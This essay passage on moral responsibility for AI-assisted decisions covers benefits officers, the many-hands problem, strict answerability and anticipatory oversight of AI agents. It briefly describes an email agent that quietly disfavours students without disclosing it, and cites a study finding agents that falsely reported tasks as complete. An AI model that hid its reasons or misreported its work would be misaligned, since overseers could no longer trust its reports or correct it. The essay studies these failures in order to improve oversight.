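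In September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view of oversight in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), writing that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It thinks a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. An officer who forms an independent view but fears dismissal if she acts on it would meet the committee's condition but not Crick's.

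The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks. An agency could then become a crumple zone for its vendor, much as an officer can for the agency. The committee wants responsibility for preventing harm to lie with those best able to prevent it. Its 20 recommendations include prior approval for high-risk systems and due diligence duties for everyone in the supply chain, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The recommendations are not law, but in *Human review* the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, already advises organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time, and to log overrides with the reasons for them.

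### Whether "meaningful" already covers all this

Defenders of the two conditions can reply that these officers never had *meaningful* control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that having a button to press is enough, and a system whose officer approves files unread does not satisfy their tracking condition. One of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. An officer threatened with dismissal might also count as lacking control. David Brink and Dana Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, hold that a responsible person must have had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, which severe pressure can take away.

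This is a fair account of what these writers mean, but it creates a dilemma for anyone who claims that understanding and control are sufficient for moral responsibility. The claim can use the two words in either a minimal or a fuller sense.

On the thin reading, the officer understands the system if she knows how it works and where it fails, and she has control if she can override it. The agency could easily verify both by checking her training record and testing the override button. But an officer without enough time meets both conditions and is not to blame for a mistake in a file she had no time to open. A defender of this reading might say that she is responsible but did nothing wrong, like the officer who had only bad options. That is less convincing here because the officer with bad options made a decision about the claimant in particular, while the officer without time decided how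 to spend her day, and the claimant's file happened to be among those she left unread.

On the rich reading, understanding includes enough time to discover the relevant facts, and control includes authority, attention, freedom from severe penalties and perhaps an option that avoids harm. None of the three officers is a counterexample on this reading, because each lacks something on the list. But it is hard to say how much of each condition is enough. Twenty minutes may be plenty for most files and too little for one that contains a forged letter. A ten-minute report does not take away the officer's control, and the loss of her livelihood might, but many penalties fall in between. If we can draw the line only by asking when it would be unfair to hold her responsible, the claim amounts to saying that she is responsible when she has everything that responsibility requires. That is true, but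 the agency cannot use it to show that she is responsible, because it would first have to settle whether she is.

The rich reading is still useful. Negligence law relies on the equally open-ended idea of reasonable care, which courts apply by comparing cases. An agency could also specify in advance how many minutes officers get, which penalties it rules out and what share of planted mistakes they have to find. Its claim that officers have meaningful control could then be tested, though a new case might still show that the list was incomplete. The agency with 160 files a day could find a problem without a new case by planting eight mistakes among them, because an officer who checked files at random would usually miss at least six.

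## Many contributors and AI agents that act unreviewed

An agency that plants mistakes to test its officers assumes that an officer with enough time could find them. That may be false if several organisations each hold part of the relevant knowledge. Suppose four parties contribute to the claimant's loss:

- Engineers at the data supplier know that its address records can be six weeks out of date, but not what the agency uses them for.
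- The developers know that their model treats a missed letter and a new address together as highly suspicious. They assume that the agency's letters go to the right place.
- The agency's managers decide which scores lead to a recommendation and whether officers phone claimants. They know nothing about the delay or the combination.
- The officer can override the recommendation, but all she sees is a missed letter and a new address.

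Together they know enough to realise that people who have just moved miss letters because the agency writes to their old address, and that the model then flags them for it. Together they also have the power to prevent this, but no single member has both the understanding and the control.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the result. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the problem to machine learning. It draws on Helen Nissenbaum's observation that the most visible cause of a mishap is often far removed from the decisions that led to it. In the claimant's case, the most visible cause of the loss is the officer's approval. Even "the developers" is a simplification,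 because separate teams build different parts of a system, often on top of other firms' software, and no one makes all the decisions.

### Finding one person or counting several

Tracing requires at least one human who can understand what the system does and who knows that others may hold her responsible for it. This requirement is useful before an agency buys the system, because a manager whose job is to find out what could go wrong might ask the supplier how old the addresses are. It is less useful after the harm. If nobody could have found out about the delay, tracing only shows that there is a responsibility gap. If one manager could have, tracing still does not determine what the supplier should answer for.

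*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) proposes something similar for organisations. Thompson argues that people who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it, and that those who could fix it may not know about it, though they usually should. He would therefore appoint overseers to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this, it is clear whom to blame, even if many hands caused the disaster. Thompson admits it is ironic to solve the problem of many hands by adding more hands. Overseers also need both independence and inside knowledge, which can conflict because inside knowledge often comes from friendships with the people they oversee.

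Thompson thinks we can hold individuals responsible more often than people assume, because some common excuses are bad. One is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuses one official, it also excuses each of her possible replacements, and nobody is responsible. Another is that an executive could not have foreseen the particular mistake. Thompson thinks she is still responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

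Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that many people can each be fully answerable for the same harm. He adopts Michael Zimmerman's view that responsibility is not like a pie, where a slice for one person leaves less for the others. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that makes a car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the sensors sometimes mistake a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

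The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that people in such cases are responsible in proportion to their causal contributions. Kiener objects that she confuses partly causing an outcome with causing part of it. If two assassins each fire a bullet and both bullets are needed to kill the victim, each assassin has partly caused the whole death, not caused half of it. He allows that a smaller contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer, but holds that the person is still answerable for the whole outcome.

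The claimant's case has the same structure. She would have kept her income if the supplier had updated her address, if the model had not used the combination, if the managers had required a phone call, or if the officer had overridden the recommendation. On Kiener's view, each of the four parties owes her a full explanation. Compensation would be divided among them, because the payments have to add up to what she lost. If she lost €800, each party might pay €200.

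Kiener sees a practical dilemma, because making everyone answer is not feasible and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people with a stronger obligation might have to answer first. The agency is a natural place to start because it chose the other contributors' products, and Article 86 of the AI Act directs requests for an explanation to the deployer.

Sharing responsibility in this way does not make up for the missing knowledge. Kiener means responsibility in the sense of strict moral answerability, which does not require fault, so the officer can owe an answer without having met the epistemic condition. Her ignorance of the delay may still excuse her from blame, and the fact that she and the supplier both contributed to the loss does not give her the supplier's knowledge.

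### Two signatures

An agency might add a second officer as a safeguard, but who is responsible would then depend on how the two officers' decisions are combined. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) counts someone as responsible for an outcome if at some point she had a strategy to prevent it. Suppose two officers review each file at the same time, and payments continue only if both override the recommendation to stop them. If both approve the recommendation, neither is responsible under this definition, because neither could have guaranteed that payments would continue by overriding it alone.

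Now suppose that either officer alone can keep the payments going. Then each could have prevented the loss, and both are responsible. According to *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), such arrangements can lead to a bystander effect or a "circle of blame". Each officer may leave the checking to the other. The claimant is still better off under this rule, because one careful officer is enough to help her.

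Whether the stricter rule leaves a gap depends on how responsibility is defined. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if she contributed to it and could have made it less likely that she would contribute, even if she lacked full control over the outcome. Both officers meet this condition, because an officer who overrides contributes nothing to the loss even if her colleague's approval stops the payments.

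But Braham and van Hees also prove that this kind of responsibility tends to fragment. Unless one person can force any outcome, a procedure can guarantee that each feature of the result has someone responsible for it only if different people can be responsible for different features. In their example, a committee hires Ben after the chairman breaks a three-way tie. Ben and Alice, the only woman, are social choice theorists, and the third candidate, Charlie, is an econometrician. Suppose one of the committee members backed Alice. She bears responsibility for the fact that the job went to a social choice theorist, because she helped to create the tie and could have voted for Charlie. But she bears none for the fact that it went to a man, because she did all she could to make that unlikely. Similarly, the officer may be responsible for this claimant's loss but not for people who have moved losing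 their income more often than others, which the claimant might have to ask the developers about.

### Responsibility that nobody has assigned

All these accounts concern who is responsible for an outcome that someone has already noticed. The four parties failed partly because nobody had the job of comparing the supplier's delay with the agency's letters. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) argues for a shared responsibility that exists before anyone assigns such jobs.

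She treats responsibility as a practice of justification, in which people owe reasons to everyone their actions affect. She takes from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel the idea that people who can discuss problems share a responsibility to discover them, debate them and make sure someone is assigned to solve them. She also draws on Iris Marion Young's work on sweatshop exploitation. Young held that everyone who takes part in the processes behind a structural injustice, including consumers and even the exploited workers, shares responsibility for changing those processes. What each person should do depends on their position and power.

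Buddeberg compares sweatshops with the working conditions of people in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data for AI systems, often on very short contracts and for pay at or below subsistence level. Looking for the person who caused a particular harm would miss most of this. She thinks the shared responsibility for AI is also ongoing, because AI and its uses keep changing, and that it covers the rules themselves, so citizens should examine, for instance, how the AI Act balances fundamental rights against innovation. She welcomes legal liability and human oversight, and wants shared responsibility to supplement them. But she doubts that organisations can always find overseers with the necessary skills.

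This is a better account of how the four parties should have behaved than of what they owe the claimant now. It also raises Thompson's worry that if everyone is responsible, nobody is likely to act. Buddeberg can reply that power makes a difference. The agency can demand to know how old the supplier's records are, whereas the claimant can do little more than complain. Young includes victims among those responsible, so the claimant also has a part in preventing similar losses, though she is not to blame for her own.

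### The secretary agent

Even when one person is in charge, it can be hard to determine who is responsible if she delegates to an AI agent. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues give the example of a research group head whose agent manages her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour.

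Each time the agent declines a meeting, there is a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already booked the time, so over a week the agent turns students away disproportionately often. The head of the group cares about mentoring and would have rejected this pattern if she had seen it.

She could approve every step. If the agent handles 40 items an hour and she spends a minute on each, approvals would take 40 minutes of every hour, which defeats the purpose of having the agent. They might not help the students either, because she would see one defensible refusal at a time and could approve them all.

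If she instead reviewed the totals on Friday, the students would already have lost a week's supervision. And she would not see the problem from a report that the agent declined 30 meetings unless she had thought to count students separately.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) also cite the speed of AI agents as a reason why oversight fails. They add that calling a system "autonomous" to explain a failure draws attention away from the permissions humans gave it. When the head of the group gave her agent permission to decline meetings, she could have set conditions.

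### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the setting of such conditions anticipatory oversight. A manager who delegates to a human assistant also sets goals beforehand and assesses the results afterwards, but the assistant picks up much of what matters through training and conversation. With an AI agent, the head of the group has to make her distal reasons explicit, including her commitment to mentoring. She does this in a normative agenda, which typically has four kinds of content:

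- *Purposes* specify what the agent should pursue and what takes priority. It might have to keep her correspondence moving, but put supervision before interviews.
- *Authorisation boundaries* specify what it may and may not do. It might be free to decline meetings but not to send out unpublished manuscripts.
- *Considerations* are the values, commitments and norms that it should weigh where the rules do not settle a case, such as the standing of the research group.
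- *Escalation triggers* specify when it must hand a decision back to her, for instance before it refuses the same student twice in a week.

The trigger in the last example would alert her at the second refusal instead of on Friday. So anticipatory oversight still involves human intervention, but she decides in advance when it should happen.

The agenda cannot be a complete list of rules, because reasons have exceptions. She may normally let the agent turn down journalists she does not know, but not an old collaborator who is writing for a newspaper. The agenda is also not enough to control the agent. Training has to make the agent respond to it, and technical limits have to restrain the agent if it does not. For example, a mail server could block files marked as confidential even if the agent tries to send them.

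Baum and colleagues expect her to improve the agenda in a repeating cycle. In the specification phase she writes it, perhaps testing a draft on simulated messages. At runtime the agent acts under it. In the inspection phase she compares what the agent did with what she wrote and with what she now realises she should have written. She may discover a commitment she had taken for granted, or a conflict between two considerations she had never ranked. Her students may object to something she had not noticed. She then revises the agenda.

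The technology has to meet three requirements for this to work:

- The agenda must be *articulable*, so that she can express reasons and their exceptions. A fixed list of rules or a hidden optimisation target would lose them.
- The agent's conduct must be *inspectable* against the agenda. The records have to show patterns across many actions, and a person has to be able to read them. A million justifications in machine-readable form would not do.
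- The agenda must be *modifiable*, so that a revision reliably changes the agent's behaviour before the next inspection, without a full round of retraining.

Inspectability is probably the hardest to achieve if it depends on the agent's own explanation of its decisions. A secretary agent could disfavour students without saying so, just as the loan applicants' religion influenced language models that rarely mentioned it. The head of the group would do better to count whom the agent refused, since the count does not depend on the agent's explanation.

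### Who answers for which failure

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways the cycle can fail and say who has to answer for each. The provider is the company that supplies the agent.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | It does not mention supervision | The head of the group |
| Translation | The system does not turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | The software reduces "put supervision first" to a ban on moving booked meetings | The provider |
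| Compliance | The agent does not act on the agenda | It sends out a manuscript that it was told to keep confidential | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agent's conduct with the agenda | The Friday review does not take place | The head of the group, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

She is open to blame for a poor agenda or a skipped review if she did less than people could reasonably expect of her. If nothing in the table went wrong and a student still lost supervision, she would be answerable but not to blame. She and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

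The table is clearer than many real cases would be. Suppose she writes "give students priority", and the agent still refuses them because journalists booked first. The provider can argue that she should have told the agent to move existing bookings, and she can reply that any competent assistant would have understood. They could rerun the same week in a simulation with more precise wording. If that solved the problem, it would support the provider only partly, because a system that needs every exception in writing may not meet the requirement of articulability.

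### Objections

Baum and colleagues concede that anticipatory oversight could create an illusion of control. An agency or a professor could produce agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions without changing what the agent does. They reply that their requirements do not prevent this but make it easier to identify. The tracking condition suggests that the professor could test for it by deleting every mention of students and running the agent on a simulated week of messages. If the agent treats the messages exactly as before, the deleted passages had no effect on how it handled that week.

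Moral luck is another difficulty. Two professors might write equally careful agendas that both overlook short-notice requests. Nothing goes wrong for the one whose students plan ahead, but the other's students lose their supervision. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal moves luck around instead of removing it, since the outcome now depends on whether the agenda happened to cover the cases that came up. They deny that bad luck turns into fault, because the unlucky professor has the excuse that she could not reasonably have anticipated the problem. That seems right about blame, but only she has to face students who lost their supervision.

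The demands on the person are a more serious problem. At 40 items an hour, the agent handles 1,600 in a 40-hour week. Inspecting each for only 30 seconds would take the head of the group more than 13 hours. Baum and colleagues want software that reduces this load and institutions that treat the time she needs as essential. They also note that her employer or funder may dictate parts of the agenda, and that students need recognised standing and resources to challenge it. Without such support, she is in much the same position as the officer with three minutes per file.

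Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of AI agents if the technical requirements cannot be met. They think the evidence suggests that current systems do not meet these requirements, and they cite a test of live agents by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not.

### Several agents and several people in charge

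Baum and colleagues limit their account of responsibility to one person who supervises one or more agents. They do not extend it to agents that negotiate with each other, to several people who share oversight, or to an institution acting as supervisor.

Suppose a student also has an agent and has told it not to pester busy people. It asks for a meeting, and the professor's agent declines. The student's agent does not ask again, so the escalation trigger for a second refusal never operates. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes such interactions between agents as another problem of many hands. Both agents followed reasonable agendas, so the table of failures does not settle who should answer for the result.

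Shared oversight causes problems even with a single agent. If one co-director of a group tells the agent to put students first and the other tells it to put the funder's deadlines first, the agent has to choose between them when both are urgent. Each instruction is sensible, but no one ranked them, and neither director had the sole job of doing so.

If the benefits agency replaced its officers with an agent that stopped payments by itself, the proposal would need further work to cover it, because the agency is an institution. The legislature, the managers and the vendor would each determine part of the agenda. The agency could follow Thompson's advice and put one manager in charge of the whole agenda, including the conflicts between its parts. She would need the authority to change it and to suspend the agent, and access to what the data supplier and the developers know, because without these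 she would only take the blame, as the officer did before.

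## Whether responsibility can exist without understanding or control

If responsibility requires understanding and control, a manager who is blamed but lacks both can only be a scapegoat. But some philosophers hold that a person can be responsible for harm she could neither foresee nor prevent, and others doubt that someone must be responsible for every harm. Kiener points out that anyone who speaks of a responsibility gap is claiming both that nobody is responsible and that somebody should be. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but that is not a gap, because nobody expects a person to answer for them. Someone who doubts that AI creates a troubling gap can therefore reject either claim.

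The doubts are easiest to test on a case in which nobody is at fault. Suppose the claimant has the same name and date of birth as a woman with a well-paid job, and a previously unseen error copies that woman's wages into the claimant's record. The officer has plenty of time and does everything she was trained to do. She phones the employer, who truthfully confirms that a woman with that name and date of birth works there. She cannot reach the claimant, who is in hospital. She approves the recommendation, and the claimant loses her income. On Matthias's view, nobody had enough control over this outcome to be responsible for it.

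### Answering for what nobody could foresee

Kiener thinks the officer still owes the claimant an answer. His model is an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. According to Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if she meets two conditions:

- She caused the harm or contributed to it.
- She had an obligation, before it happened, to guard against harm of that type.

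Drivers have an obligation to guard against collisions, so the lorry driver meets both conditions, even though he took every reasonable precaution. The officer meets them too, because her role obliges her to protect people who qualify. The causal condition excludes someone who was merely ready to do harm. If a developer's faulty backup system would have caused a car to crash, but the owner's settings made it crash first, only the owner is answerable.

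Kiener calls this *strict* moral answerability, by analogy with offences that do not require intention, recklessness or negligence. It is milder than strict liability, because a driver who shows that he took due care escapes blame. His answer can be short, and he might say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the child's family are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it. The driver does not have to explain the accident in technical terms. Likewise, an officer can tell the claimant what she checked and why she approved, even if nobody can explain the software's output.

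Kiener's argument for this kind of responsibility starts from an observation by the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who had a reason to take the children to the beach today, and did not, still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver did everything his obligation required, but the death his precautions were meant to prevent still happened. For Kiener, the next best thing is for him to answer the family's questions, which acknowledges that they have a claim on him. Walking away and calling the death bad luck that has nothing to do with him would be callous and would add disrespect to their loss.

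Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. The philosopher David Enoch offers a rival explanation, that the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can and ought to make himself responsible. On both accounts, it would be wrong for him to walk away, so the example does not settle which is right.

### Whether an earlier opportunity is a kind of control

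The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable. In his view, a person answers only for what reflects her judgement, which means that either she still endorses her reasons for what she did, or it makes sense for her to change how she decides so that it doesn't happen again. The driver had no reason to hit a child and has nothing to change. Shoemaker also argues that answerability requires both the ability to respond to the reasons against one's conduct and an opportunity to do so in the situation. Neither the claimant's file nor the employer's reply gave the officer that opportunity. Another critic might go further and call strict answerability a contradiction in terms, an objection that Kiener takes up in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024).

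Baum and colleagues set out Kiener's reply to Shoemaker. Kiener accepts that answerability requires both ability and opportunity but distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. A *situational* opportunity is the chance to notice and respond to a reason at the moment of acting. A *prior* opportunity is the chance to take meaningful precautions against a type of harm. Taking precautions is itself a response to the reasons against the harm, because people take precautions for those reasons. The officer had no situational opportunity to discover the mix-up, but she had a prior opportunity to guard against mistaken identity, and she used it when she phoned the employer.

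This is a good reply to Shoemaker, but it brings back much of the two conditions. To take precautions against a type of harm, a person needs some idea that it might occur and some means of making it less likely. The officer knew that records can be wrong, and she could check them. So Kiener's account doesn't require foresight of the particular error or control at the moment of acting, but it still requires some foresight and some control.

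His view is harder to defend when a person had no prior opportunity to take precautions. The officer who has ten minutes for 160 files contributes to the claimant's loss, and her role obliges her to protect people who qualify. Baum and colleagues hold that anyone with such an obligation also has an opportunity to take precautions, but this officer could do almost nothing except protest to her managers. If her obligation is limited to what she could do, her answerability depends on her control after all. If it is not, she has to answer for a harm she had no means of guarding against, and Kiener's reply to Shoemaker does not cover her case.

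Foresight matters in a similar way. Kiener assumes that everyone who helps develop or use an AI system shares a general obligation to guard against the harms normally associated with it. It is hard to see how the data supplier's engineers could have been obliged to guard against lost benefits if they had no reason to think anyone's benefits were at risk.

Strict answerability therefore resembles tracing, which also looks for responsibility at an earlier time. But when we trace a crash back to a drunk driver's decision to drink, we find a fault, whereas Kiener requires only an opportunity. He can therefore hold people answerable in cases where Matthias finds nobody to blame, and they can both be right.

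Kiener also suggests that once victims can reliably get answers, it is unclear what they would still need blame for. He doesn't want to abolish blame, since an answer may reveal that somebody was at fault. The prospect of blame should therefore still encourage people to take care, because it works only on those who could have taken more care, and their answers should reveal a fault. When nobody was at fault, as in the case of the two women with the same name, blame would serve little purpose.

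### Taking responsibility

Kiener (2025) also develops Enoch's idea that people can take responsibility. He regards this as a possible "normative power", an ability, like promising, to change what people owe one another just by communicating the intention to do so. On this view, a person who helped to make or use an AI system could become answerable for the harm it caused by declaring herself answerable.

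Such a declaration has limits. Some philosophers have proposed that military commanders accept blame in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Kiener objects that blame presupposes fault, so a faultless commander cannot become blameworthy by volunteering. It also matters who volunteers. The claimant might well feel insulted if a stranger claimed responsibility for her loss, or suspect an attempt to distract her from the people who were involved.

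Kiener can answer the objection that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing, because the volunteer was already strictly answerable. By stepping forward, she changes whom others may fairly call upon. If a dozen people are answerable, it is arbitrary to single one out unless she has volunteered. The director of the benefits agency could volunteer, so that the claimant would not have to choose between the officer, the managers and the vendor.

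The obvious weakness of this proposal is that nobody may volunteer to take responsibility. An agency could make doing so a condition of the director's job, which is easier to justify for answerability than for blame. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, raise a different worry, that the proposal does not fully explain why it matters *who* ends up responsible. A director who knows nothing about how wage records reach the agency can apologise to the claimant and promise an investigation, but she cannot tell the claimant much until she has investigated.

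In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that the makers of AI systems have a duty to take responsibility even if they are not to blame. The argument relies on ordinary cases of vicarious responsibility, in which one person is responsible for what another does. In one example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The child's parents should apologise, make sure that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as someone at the next table might, they would misunderstand part of what it means to be a parent.

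Goetze explains this by saying that the parents are "morally entangled" with what the child does. People are entangled in this way when it is unclear how far their agency extends into the behaviour of someone or something else. The parents shaped the child, although the child acted alone. Developers shape a learning system in a comparable way when they choose its training data, set the goals it learns to pursue and decide when its training is complete. They therefore owe the victims something close to what a culpable person would owe, including an apology, an explanation and help in repairing the harm. They may also take some credit when the system does good.

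Goetze considers laws and professional codes inadequate on their own because they can assign responsibility to developers without explaining why it should be theirs. Entanglement supplies a reason, but according to Goetze that reason is stronger the more important the connection is to a person's identity, which is why parents usually owe more for their children than citizens do for their state. If that is right, an engineer who sees her work as a vocation might owe the claimant more than a colleague who did the same work but thinks of it only as a job. The claimant could fairly object that her entitlement to an apology should not depend on how an engineer sees herself.

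Goetze also singles out computing professionals because they are in the best position to anticipate harm and correct it. This reason depends on knowledge and control rather than on anyone's identity. By contrast, the clearest examples of responsibility without control include a person who apologises for a bigoted relative and an employee who apologises for pollution she had no direct part in causing. It seems decent of them to apologise, but it is less clear that anyone could demand it.

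### Command and supervision

Johannes Himmelreich and Sven Nyholm keep the control condition and argue that people have more control over autonomous machines than Matthias allows. Himmelreich focuses on people in command. Vallor and Vierkant count him among those who say that a person who deploys a "predictably unpredictable" system is plainly responsible for the harm it does. Even if she could not have foreseen the particular accident, she could have decided not to use such a machine for the task.

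Defenders of the responsibility gap usually reply that society would lose too much by refusing to use these systems, especially as they become safer overall. This may show that the decision to deploy them was justified, in which case nobody should blame the person who made it. But it doesn't show that she lacked control over it. A manager who buys software because it makes fewer mistakes than officers do can still answer for buying it.

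Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* questions the idea that machines act on their own, outside any particular person's control. He proposes treating what an automated car does as the result of a collaboration in which a human is in charge. Danaher explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that, on this view, people can be responsible for what others do under their supervision and direction without controlling the immediate causes, so the same should hold for machines. A related proposal compares such machines with trained animals, whose owners are responsible for what they do.

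*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (de Jong, 2019) attributes to Nyholm the view that automated cars do not threaten human responsibility as long as people can control them, if only indirectly, and update them. The power to update matters most once people know about a fault. If the agency learns about the two women with the same name but leaves the software unchanged, and the same mistake then costs another claimant her income, the managers clearly had control over that second mistake. It is less clear that their power to update the software gave them control over the first one, which nobody knew to look for.

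De Jong objects that many people may be involved without obviously collaborating. This is true of the data supplier's engineers and the benefits officer, who have never met and don't direct each other. The engineers don't even know that the benefits software exists. Vallor and Vierkant mention another objection to Nyholm, raised by Heinrichs, that responsibility may be spread over so many people that it would be unjust to punish any of them for their small part. Supervision works well as a model only where an organisation has appointed somebody to supervise the whole system, as Thompson recommended.

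### Whether a gap would matter

The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that if no human is responsible and the machine is not a fitting target of blame, there is no responsibility gap to fill, and demanding a culprit is a mistake. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs asks pessimists to say more about when such gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already given carelessness, uncompensated victims and scapegoating as reasons for concern. But society can deal with much of this without finding somebody to blame. A public fund could compensate the claimant, and inspectors could fine an agency that makes too many mistakes. People would probably scapegoat less if they accepted that some harms have no culprit.

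Vallor and Vierkant doubt that this is always enough. They imagine an automated car that drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, and argue that a corporate fine would not satisfy the victims or restore public trust. They may well be right, but such an incident would raise a strong suspicion that somebody had neglected an obvious danger and was therefore blameworthy in the ordinary way. The example is therefore weaker evidence about harms for which everyone has a good excuse.

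Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. In their view, either no one is to blame for a harm, or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is that a machine may impose more risk than is morally acceptable, which they call a "control gap" because the machine has less control than it should. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and that two more precise concepts should replace it.

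Their proposal changes the purpose of control from having someone to blame to keeping people safe. Suppose the agency can choose between two systems that each handle 160 cases a day. The first wrongly stops eight people's payments a day, and a careless manager is to blame each time. The second wrongly stops one person's payments a day, and nobody is to blame. An agency that wanted control in order to have someone to blame would choose the first system, although it harms seven more people a day, while an agency that wanted control for safety would choose the second. The agency can also close a control gap before anyone is harmed, whereas the question of blame arises only afterwards.

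But somebody still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The person who loses her income under the safer system can ask why the agency accepted one such loss a day, and whether it could have prevented hers at a reasonable cost. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "deflationists", who treat the responsibility gap as a false problem, for underestimating the gaps in moral and political accountability. Their criticism applies here if an agency thinks it has nothing more to explain once the error rate is acceptable. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's proposal makes it less important to have someone to blame, but the agency still needs officials who can justify the risk.

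### Gaps to welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good. His argument is about tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can reconcile them. Earlier, in 2016, he had raised the concern that robots would create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but find no fitting target.

One of Danaher's examples is a doctor with two patients, aged 80 and 50, who has the time and resources to save only one. Some philosophers deny that she faces a real dilemma, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Others say that she should work out which choice saves more years of healthy life, and that this settles the matter. Danaher, drawing on Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, replies that neither argument removes the conflict for the person who has to choose, and that even a justified choice leaves a moral "taint".

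Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. In *illusionism*, people persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic. In *delegation*, they pass it to somebody else. In *responsibilisation*, they make it themselves and live with the psychological consequences. All three have drawbacks, but delegating to a machine may do less harm than delegating to a person, who would then have to live with the choice. This benefit is lost if people insist on holding a human responsible for what the machine chose. Danaher therefore concludes that people should sometimes accept the responsibility gap.

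Letting software make the choice might give this relief to the officer who had to either stop the claimant's payments or let her brother take most of them. But somebody would have to decide how the software should weigh the two harms, and that person would be making the tragic choice in advance for many claimants. Danaher acknowledges that some designs make the burdens of tragic choices worse, which he calls a "meta-tragedy". He also does not claim that all responsibility gaps are good or that it is always right to delegate.

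Another difficulty is that many tragic choices have ordinary causes. The officer had only bad options because no social worker could visit until the following month. A distressed officer would complain to her managers, but if software made hundreds of such choices, the managers might never hear that they needed another social worker.

### Mutual vulnerability

Vallor and Vierkant call the epistemic and control conditions a "red herring" in the debate about AI, because people often fail to meet them even without machines. Stereotypes, hunger and tiredness influence people's decisions without their noticing. Some experiments suggest that national flags can shift votes towards more centrist parties and that pictures of disgusted or disgusting faces can change moral ratings, though Vallor and Vierkant note that other researchers dispute how reliable such findings are. When people explain their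 actions, they often invent reasons or omit the ones that mattered. If gaps in knowledge and control were enough to remove responsibility, people would rarely be responsible for what they do, with or without AI.

Vallor and Vierkant draw on Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer for another justification of holding people responsible, which is that it helps make them more responsible agents. On this view, resentment and demands for an answer are partly a way of teaching. Vallor and Vierkant argue that these reactions work because the people involved are vulnerable to each other. A person who has hurt someone can be moved by the victim's anger or feel ashamed, but software cannot. Large organisations also put many of the people behind the software out of the victims' reach. Vallor and Vierkant call the resulting asymmetry a vulnerability gap.

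This describes something the two conditions miss. The officer hears the claimant's voice on the telephone and may remember it when she opens the next file, but the developers who decided how to score a missed letter never hear it. The agency could address this by requiring managers and developers to sit in on appeals, although they would not learn any more about the model there.

The research is less convincing as a reason to set aside the conditions of understanding and control. An officer may not know everything that influences her judgement, but she can still know that she is stopping someone's income. Vallor and Vierkant themselves say that the research does not conclusively show that the conditions must be abandoned.

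Their own justification also seems to need the conditions of understanding and control. If blame is meant to improve people's conduct, it has to reach people who could have acted better. Blaming the officer for the mix-up between the two women would teach her nothing useful, and it might teach her never to stop anyone's payments. Vulnerability alone is also a poor guide to whom to blame. A claimant's anger can hurt the officer more easily than anyone else, which is what makes her a moral crumple zone.

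### What kind of responsibility each view preserves

These philosophers disagree less than it appears, because they are often trying to preserve different things.

| View | What it preserves | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Strict answerability (Kiener) | A duty to answer to the victim | An earlier opportunity to take precautions |
| Moral entanglement (Goetze) | Duties to apologise, explain and help | Usually a part in shaping the system |
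| Command and supervision (Himmelreich, Nyholm) | Responsibility for the machine's actions, including blame for poor decisions | The power to withhold, direct or update the system |
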